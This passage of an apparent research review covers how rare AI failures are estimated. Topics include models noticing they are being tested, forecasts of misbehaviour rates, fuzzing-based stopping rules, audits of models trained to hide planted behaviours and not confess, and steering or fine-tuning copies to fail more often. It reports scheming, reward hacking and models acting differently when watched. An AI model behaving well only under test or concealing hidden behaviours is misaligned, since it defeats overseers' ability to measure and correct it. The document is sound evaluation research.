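A model that realises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently. If it behaves better than usual, the test will underestimate failures in deployment. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

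To measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also had monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it. The table compares real traffic and simulation with two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and one for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

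| Share of GPT-5.2 conversations | Real traffic | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The other rows show that GPT-5.2 often thought about oversight without being asked, and far more in the alignment tests than in real or simulated use.

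Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the weak forecasts from Challenging Prompts, since those prompts also come from real conversations. It is a greater concern for artificial scenarios, including many that auditor models write during a search. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

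A model may still notice that it is being tested when its deployment is simulated. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated it on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several different models had produced the original sessions, so differences between models may explain part of the gap between the original and simulated sessions. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That supports the comparison between the two models, but Astra's actual rate of misbehaviour could still be higher than in the simulation if it sometimes noticed the test without mentioning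 it.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

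In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this test to five models. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure involving tools and long tasks, which are mostly absent from the older conversations. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

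Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for adversarial tests. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judge objected to their replies to WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a model writes artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

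This suggests that adversarial tests can rank models in the same order as ordinary prompts do, even if their failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in use. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may partly reflect common failures, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals. If so, the agreement between the rankings is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll also had no private traffic from the other companies to check either ranking against.

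### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a sample

Deployment simulation can only count failures that occur in its sample. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures that hadn't occurred yet, using each prompt's elicitation probability (its chance of causing a failure in a single reply). Even if 1,000 prompts produce no failures, some were more likely to cause one than others, and the highest probabilities help predict the failures a larger sample would contain.

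Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In a sample of n prompts, the highest probability will usually be somewhere near Q(n). To forecast how Q(n) grows, Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, these largest values follow one of three patterns. The researchers assumed a pattern called the Gumbel distribution and converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

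ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Under their assumption, the share of prompts that score above a high value ψ follows

ln(share) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting the share to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 3,000. Then −ln Q(n) is about 16 for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000, so it halves when n grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, it should be about 4 for n = 10,000 and 2 for n = 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.8% and 14%. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 prompts would forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will elicit a failure about once in seven tries.

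In the main experiment, a version of Claude without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely older Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They used the probabilities of that sentence's tokens, so they didn't need to generate any replies.

The forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the rest must have been very far off. 34% were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

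Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a high threshold, when none in the sample had, were better, with an average error of about sixfold. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single reply,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if every prompt is nearly safe. The average error for these forecasts was about 20-fold.

Counting only a particular sentence as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same help in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When every prompt in the sample had an elicitation probability below 50% but a later prompt exceeded 50%, the forecasts gave a warning 75% of the time. Forecasts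 also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

Jones and colleagues argue that searching directly for failures can find ones too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if the search looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a poor solution. Their own forecasting method also depends on assumptions, and they suggest using both. In one experiment, they used the forecasts to decide whether an attacker should spend its budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that succeeded more often.

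### Future use that doesn't resemble the sample

Both methods assume that future inputs will resemble the ones in the sample. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption over a few releases. Jones and colleagues didn't test it, because they drew their samples and their simulated deployments from the same set of prompts. In their main experiment, an attacker model wrote the prompts, so the results show what the same attacker would achieve with up to 1,000 times as many prompts, rather than how often users would encounter the failure.

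OpenAI says its deployment simulation experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Detecting a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 real conversations. After allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. Their audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

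Users hit the severe region S from the earlier example once in a million inputs, which is below both limits. A simulation of 200,000 conversations would have an 18% chance of including at least one input from S. If prompts outside S came gradually closer to failing, the highest elicitation probabilities would show the trend, and extrapolation could help. But if S is isolated, with no near-misses, the ten highest scores would come from unrelated prompts, and nobody could tell from the forecast that S exists.

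Even a very large sample of old conversations won't contain the attacks that people devise for the new model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously after release, which would help developers notice these attacks as they appear in traffic. Developers still have to search to find new attacks before release, and OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming rather than a replacement for it.

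## What does a search that finds nothing show?

A search that finds nothing can also make a system look safer than it is. If a red team attacks a model for a month and never gets it to help with a weapon, the developer still can't conclude that the failure is rare or absent. When random sampling finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their frequency. No such rule applies to a search, because its result depends on how good the search was as well as on the model.

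Most of the theory on this problem comes from fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any crash a program. A fuzzer often runs for days without finding a crash, and its user has to decide when to stop.

### Counting what has appeared only once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing a program to surveying insects in a rainforest. Just as an ecologist sorts the insects they catch into species, a fuzzer sorts the inputs it runs into "species" by what the program does, for example by the path each input takes through the code. Either sample will miss some rare species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next insect or input belongs to a species not seen before.

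Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate this probability while working on German naval codes in the Second World War:

discovery probability ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The formula works because, if the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, any of them could equally well have come last. In f₁ of the tests, the species appeared in no other test, so each of those would have been a discovery if it had come last. The chance that the last test is a discovery is therefore about f₁/n, and the next test has nearly the same chance.

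A simulation in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* draws 2,000 times from a code book in which some entries are much more likely than others. In one run, 802 entries appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next draw would be a new entry was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of 1,000 further draws, 41.2% were entries that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

The same estimate can also put an upper bound on the probability of a crash. Suppose an input that causes a crash counts as a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing. If the fuzzer has found no crashes, every crashing input belongs to an undiscovered species. The probability that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the probability that it belongs to a new species.

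Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found about 4,900 paths and no crashes. It had seen 447 paths only once, so the estimated discovery probability was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide to the chance of finding another. At 24 hours, AFL had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for the next one was about 15 minutes.

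If AFL's inputs were independent draws, the rule of three would put the crash rate below about 5 in 100 million after 63.6 million inputs with no crashes. That limit is 150 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. Good–Turing is still useful because it measures how much new behaviour the fuzzer is finding, which a count of crashes can't do. Both limits apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and Böhme notes that for AFL these depend on the files it starts from and the ways it can alter them.

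### Why a search that learns breaks the estimate

AFL is a greybox fuzzer, which means it keeps any input that reaches new code and makes later inputs by altering the ones it has kept. Its inputs are therefore not independent draws. A blackbox fuzzer always alters the same starting files, whatever the results.

In a talk, Böhme (2023) described a program that reads four characters and crashes only if they are "bad!". Each character can take 256 values, so random sampling would take about 4 billion tries on average to find the crash. A greybox fuzzer changes one character at a time. It takes about 1,000 tries to find an input that starts with "b", and keeps that input because it reaches new code. It then takes about another 2,000 tries to find "ba", 3,000 to find "bad" and 4,000 to find "bad!", for a total of about 10,000.

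At the start of this search, the next input usually has no chance of causing the crash, because one change can't fix four wrong characters. Once the fuzzer has kept an input that starts with "bad", each new input has about a 1 in 4,000 chance. A tester who measured the risk early would have greatly underestimated the chance that the same fuzzer would soon cause the crash.

Good–Turing fails in this example too, because it relies on paths that have appeared exactly once, and the fuzzer makes its rare finds common by building on them. When the fuzzer first finds an input starting with "b", that path has appeared once. The fuzzer then alters this input about half the time, and most alterations keep the "b", so the path soon appears again. No path has then appeared exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero, although the next input has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a discovery.

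*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) called this problem adaptive bias. The original *STADS* study had fuzzed six programs with AFL for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate despite the fuzzer's learning. In one clear miss, the method forecast ten minutes into a run that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it had covered 83.3%. The 2021 paper was much less favourable, concluding that estimators made for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understate the risk of a greybox fuzzer. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the real risk was that low.

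*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) describes the experiments, in which the researchers altered another greybox fuzzer, LibFuzzer, to calculate the true discovery probability and compared it with the estimates in runs of up to a billion inputs. They also simulated fuzzing to show how the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during a run.

They proposed two kinds of correction. A reset estimator counts only the species seen once since a recent point at which the fuzzer added an input to its collection. A mean-local estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each input in the collection, using only the tests made by altering that input, and then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input. The mean-local estimator almost never underestimated the true discovery probability, and its estimates varied the least.

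However, it can be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both corrections in 20 greybox runs of 24 hours on each of eight programs. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average, which would have given an engineer false reassurance. The mean-local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, which made it too loose a limit to be much help. For the database program SQLite, its average estimate was above 4, although a probability can't exceed 1. One common cause of high estimates is that newly added inputs get a high default value until the fuzzer has tried altering them.

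The researchers' analysis also suggested that adaptive bias fades as a run goes on, because the fuzzer has less left to learn. A later proposal is to trust the estimates once the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by running fuzzers with and without feedback and checking whether the two estimates of total reachable code agree at that point. They would also use artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. They warn that the bias might level off or grow again instead of shrinking steadily.

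### Forecasting discoveries and counting them properly

Testers may also want to know how much a longer run would find. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, took stretches of a run short enough that the fuzzer's behaviour changed little within them. They shuffled the results within each stretch to resemble independent draws, then estimated each stretch's rate of new discoveries. These rates fell along a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the researchers extended the line to predict later rates.

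In tests on 30 week-long runs for each of five programs, the method's average error ranged from 0.07 to 0.9 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.2 to 2.9 for an existing method that assumes independent draws. The existing method predicted too few discoveries on four of the five programs. The new method's estimates of when to stop were also too early. At the time when it predicted that discoveries would have slowed to a chosen rate, the actual rate was typically still 1.4 to 2.4 times as high.

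Good–Turing can also err in the opposite direction, even when the tests are independent. The argument for the formula relies on each input belonging to one species, but testers often count blocks of code, and a single input can run hundreds of them. Lee and Böhme describe a program with a rarely used section. After 99 inputs, 4 blocks have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 4%. The next input enters the rare section and runs about 1,000 new blocks, and the estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 1,021%.

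They count inputs instead of blocks, dividing the number of inputs that reached at least one block that no other input reached by the total number of inputs. In the example, that gives 3/100. In one 24-hour blackbox run on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks appeared exactly once, but they came from only 59 inputs. When the researchers ran the same number of new inputs, 58 of these reached code that the first run had missed.

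Across eight programs, the new estimate's typical error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. The table shows when a blackbox fuzzer reached a chosen discovery probability and when each estimate reached it.

| Program and target | Actual time, minutes | Good–Turing | Counting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 356 | 7.2 |
| FreeType, 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 355 | 92 |
| libpng, 1 in 10 million | 292 | 565 | 539 |
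| libpcap, 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 781 | 567 |

The improvement is very large for SQLite and small for libpng, where few blocks appeared together for the first time. Even an accurate discovery probability is a loose upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code doesn't contain one. On four programs with real bugs, the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding another bug, and the Good–Turing estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times that chance.

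### When a red team finds nothing

These experiments used ordinary programs, so applying them to language models is an inference. The simplest case is an attacker model that doesn't learn during the test. Suppose it sends 10,000 independent prompts, none of the replies is a failure, and testers sort the replies into kinds. If 40 kinds appeared exactly once, the next reply has about a 0.4% chance of being a new kind. The rule of three puts the chance of a failure below 0.03%. Both figures apply only to prompts from this attacker, so they don't put an upper limit on how often users will cause a failure.

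An attacker that repeats itself, like the one that kept asking about being invisible, will produce a very low Good–Turing estimate. If it draws much the same reply every time, hardly any kind of reply will appear only once, so the search will look nearly complete. That attacker may have little left to discover, but a different one could still find new failures easily.

Like greybox fuzzers, attackers that build on near-misses can become more likely to succeed as the search goes on, so a low early success rate may greatly understate what they would achieve with more time. A red team that stops after a week without finding a failure could be in the same position as the fuzzer that has just found "bad".

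In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme interprets the Good–Turing estimate as the estimated chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. For a red team, the equivalent claim would cover outsiders with similar skill, tools and time, but not someone who invents a new kind of attack.

More resources alone may help attackers less than expected. In data from Böhme's talk, finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate required an exponentially growing number of machines, because each new vulnerability was harder to find than the last. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a red team that doubles its budget and still finds nothing has learned only a little more.

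Testers can draw a conclusion about the severe region S from the earlier example only if they know how likely their search was to find it. If each test has a 50% chance of landing in S, ten tests without a failure would be almost conclusive, since the chance of missing S ten times is 0.1%. If the search can't reach S at all, testers would learn nothing about it from a million clean tests. This is the same problem as under-coverage in importance sampling. A clean search puts an upper limit on the failure frequency only if the search would probably have found failures more frequent than that limit.

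### Planting failures to test the search

Researchers can measure a search's chance of success by planting failures and counting how many it finds, as software researchers do with faults in code. For language models, they train a model to misbehave in a particular way and then give it to an auditor that doesn't know what the behaviour is.

The Anthropic red-teaming agent described earlier found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. That suggests a detection rate of 70%, but with only ten behaviours the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Suppose developers believe there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If P is that chance and d is the detection rate, the chance that the behaviour exists after a clean audit is

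P(1 − d) / (1 − P · d),

assuming that reviewers dismiss all false alarms. With a detection rate of 70%, the chance falls from 20% to 7%. With a rate of 35%, it falls to 14%, and with a rate of 5% it hardly changes.

Repeating the audit may not help much. If the agent has a 70% chance of finding each behaviour, three independent audits would all miss a given behaviour only 2.7% of the time. But if it always finds seven of the behaviours and never finds the other three, further audits by the same agent will find nothing new.

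*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious. The researchers planted the behaviours in different ways and trained the models not to confess to them. The success rate of audits depended heavily on this training. Behaviours taught through artificial documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations, and better training against confession made audits harder. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be wrong for another kind, let alone for natural failures.

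A missed behaviour is also hard to interpret if the attempt to plant it in the model failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the comparison model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An auditor that found the behaviour in exactly those seven would have a detection rate of 54% across all 13 models, but 100% across the models that passed.

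The paper's own method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven models, but this result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%. Excluding the other six models made the experiment cleaner, but it may also have made the task easier. Some of them may have had a weaker form of the behaviour, and natural failures can also be weak and inconsistent.

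Planted failures may differ from natural ones in other ways. Meyer objected that artificial software faults differ from the mistakes programmers really make, and the same objection applies here. Researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, and an auditor may think of the same ones. Probably nobody would have planted calculator hacking before it appeared in ChatGPT. But a natural failure may be easier to find than a planted one if the model hasn't been trained to hide it.

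Testers could check how many failures their search misses by running it on an older model whose failures in real use are already known. This test would still make the search look somewhat better than it is, because the auditor's training data may include descriptions of those failures, and the known failures would not include any that nobody has noticed.

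## How accurate are corrected estimates for language models?

In theory, importance sampling and multilevel splitting can turn a search into an estimate of failure frequency. To check the estimates, researchers need to know the true frequency, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. Yang and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion tests to measure a one-in-a-billion event with a standard error of 10%. Most studies have therefore used small models and events that are easy to recognise.

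Some of these studies draw random inputs and have the model always give its most probable reply, while others fix the prompt and vary only the reply. An estimate for a fixed prompt covers only that prompt, so testers still need to know how often users send it.

### Random inputs to small models

Wu and Hilton tested one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They fed the models strings of independently drawn tokens and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. They chose target tokens for which this happened on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They knew these rates from running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions.

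They tried two importance samplers, which search for inputs that produce the target token and then reweight them. One uses gradients to favour promising tokens at each position separately. The other is the random walk described earlier, which alters a whole input step by step.

They also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without searching for an input that makes the model fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that these methods could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour than methods that have to find such an input.

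One such method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations for each input just before the model chooses its next token. It splits them into a part relevant to the target token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token. Some combinations may produce it even if none of the thousand inputs did. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts don't vary independently.

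Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from activations, and that both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. However, before scoring each method's estimates, they adjusted them using a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Among other things, this replaced estimates of zero with small positive numbers. Testers who don't know any true probabilities can't make this adjustment.

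### Estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu used the same models and distributions but left out the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, both importance samplers often found no input that produced them, so their estimates were zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and draws a population of samples from it. Each sample's score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, and the score is negative until the model would choose the target. Splitting works better on activations than on text because activations can change by tiny amounts, while the smallest change to a text is a whole token.

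Splitting was usually closer to the truth than QLD, but which method came out ahead depended on how the researchers penalised underestimates. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

where p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. This penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. A squared error on a logarithmic scale treats them equally.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error in powers of ten |
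|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 4 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 1 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 4 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite |

Splitting did better than QLD on all three models when scored by squared logarithmic error, but QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss because it rarely incurred that loss's heavy penalty for underestimating. Parulekar and Liu also designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Under this loss, splitting was the best method on two models and tied with QLD on the third when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but QLD was best when underestimates were penalised much more.

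They suggest that a cautious safety audit might prefer the method that overestimates. That makes sense if the method overestimates reliably, but QLD overestimates because of a faulty assumption about activations, and that assumption may not fail in the same direction on another model.

None of the estimates was precise. The estimators' errors had a spread of between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude across target tokens, and a spread of one order of magnitude means that tenfold errors are common. The true values were also uncertain for the rarest tokens, but not by enough to explain most of the estimators' errors. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

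Splitting also sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, because the fitted distribution didn't match the extremes of the real one, and it can find activations that no actual text would produce. These experiments covered only a single next token, in models with at most four layers, after random strings that look nothing like users' prompts.

Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues for estimating the probability of rare events by analysing a network mathematically, without running it on any samples. The method can beat ordinary sampling, but so far it applies only to simple networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

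### Random inputs to current models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method needs only the target's replies. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using a small open model's internal representation of its vocabulary. The prompts have no intended meaning, but testers know exactly which distribution they are sampling from because each prompt is a fixed function of the random numbers.

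The researchers looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power. A run normally starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that come closest to the failure, and slightly alters their random numbers to produce new prompts. Each further level takes 900 more queries. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the failure, the method just counts the failures.

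GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts. In nearly every case it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a high reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1 in about 3,000 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate for failures rarer than those they checked.

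The estimates depended heavily on which model generated the prompts. Switching models changed the estimated frequency by up to about 60-fold, and neither model's prompts gave consistently higher figures. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but not to estimate how often the failures happen in deployment. Correcting accurately for the search doesn't fix errors caused by using the wrong operating distribution.

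### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Reweighting is easier when the prompt stays fixed, because testers can calculate the weights exactly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how often five open models give harmful replies.

The researchers first sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled its replies normally, it gave at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may be due to error, since with more tries the judge has more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one.

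To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues drew replies from an unsafe version of the model and reweighted them. They made the unsafe version by activation steering. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, which makes harmful replies more likely.

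Stronger steering produces more failures, but they may look less like the original model's failures, which makes the weights unstable. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mixed the original model's token probabilities into the unsafe version's at every step. They also let the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply, and the original model wrote the rest. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to all the requests.

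The estimates from 1,000 replies by the unsafe version mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked on harmless but leading questions that sometimes cause a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it reduced the number of samples most when those failures were rare.

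The comparison is a weak test for rare failures, though. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply produces only one on average in 10,000 tries, and the researchers left out requests that produced no harmful replies. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, about 90% of such requests would be left out, and nearly all the rest would have a measured probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. The method also gave some much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary replies can't confirm or refute.

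### Training the copy to fail

Activation steering needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and finding suitable settings requires some failures to learn from. For a one-in-a-billion failure, testers may have neither. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to fail more often, without needing to see a failure first. They call the method Iterative Unalignment, and it works as follows:

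1. Draw 128 replies from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Score each reply with a surrogate, a measure that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, even if the failure hasn't happened.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to increase the surrogate minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. Adjust λ, and repeat from step 1.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy, draw new replies and reweight them.

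The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one used in training attacker models. If λ is too small, the copy learns only a few ways of failing, so the estimate comes out too low. If λ is too large, the copy hardly ever fails.

The right value of λ changes during training, so the method adjusts it using the effective sample size. It raises λ when a few replies carry too much of the weight and lowers it when the weights are more even than they need to be. The method first calculates the effective sample size from all replies, then from failures alone once they make up a tenth of the replies.

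This can't detect a way of failing that the copy never produces, so the choice of surrogate matters a lot. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes data. A surrogate that rewards any delete command would waste some samples on attempts without permission, but it would cover every way the failure could happen. A surrogate that rewards only one way of obtaining permission could miss most of the risk, and the penalty wouldn't recover the missing cases.

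The tests of the method used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing within 10 to 50 generated tokens, with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

Ordinary replies are enough to estimate the true probability of these events. At each step of a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it appears, then averaging the totals over many replies, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at least once. If a token has a probability of 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 steps, that reply's total is one in a billion, even though the token never appears. Every reply therefore provides information about every token. For the rarest events, the standard error was only about 1%.

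With 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the method's estimates for a typical event rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true frequency (the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude). Errors on the larger model were generally higher.

Ordinary sampling would have needed far more computation to get within a factor of ten that reliably. For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, training and using the copy took less than 1/800 as much computation on GPT-2. The table compares the samples needed for different events within ten generated tokens. The last column shows how many times more computation ordinary sampling needed than training and using the copy.

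| Event on GPT-2 | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the copy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| "the", then "was", then "connect" | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", then "was", then "and" | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

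The drop from 1,750 to 35 and 11 is partly because the three-word events are less rare, and ordinary sampling takes more computation for rarer events. But complexity also matters, because the copy has to cover more ways for the event to happen when the words can come in any order. The method needed more samples in that case even though the event was more common. For the last event in the table, training took so much computation that the method as a whole used about 60 times as much as ordinary sampling.

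Yang and colleagues also compared their method with a stronger baseline, an older method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly alters parts of a reply. The older method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with more computing power than the new method used for an estimate from 128 replies.

The researchers avoided judging the methods by average squared error, which can make a bad estimator look good. An estimate that is ten times too high has a relative squared error of 81, but one that is too low has an error of at most 1. For a token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were the most scattered and mostly too low, yet by squared error they showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling.

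These are the best-verified results for very rare events in language models, but they could be checked only because the events were so simple. To estimate the chance that a single token appears, testers would do better to use the shortcut that gave the true probabilities. No such shortcut exists for a failure such as dangerous advice, which a judge can recognise only after reading the reply. Testers would also have to find a surrogate for that failure, and they couldn't check their estimate against a known answer.

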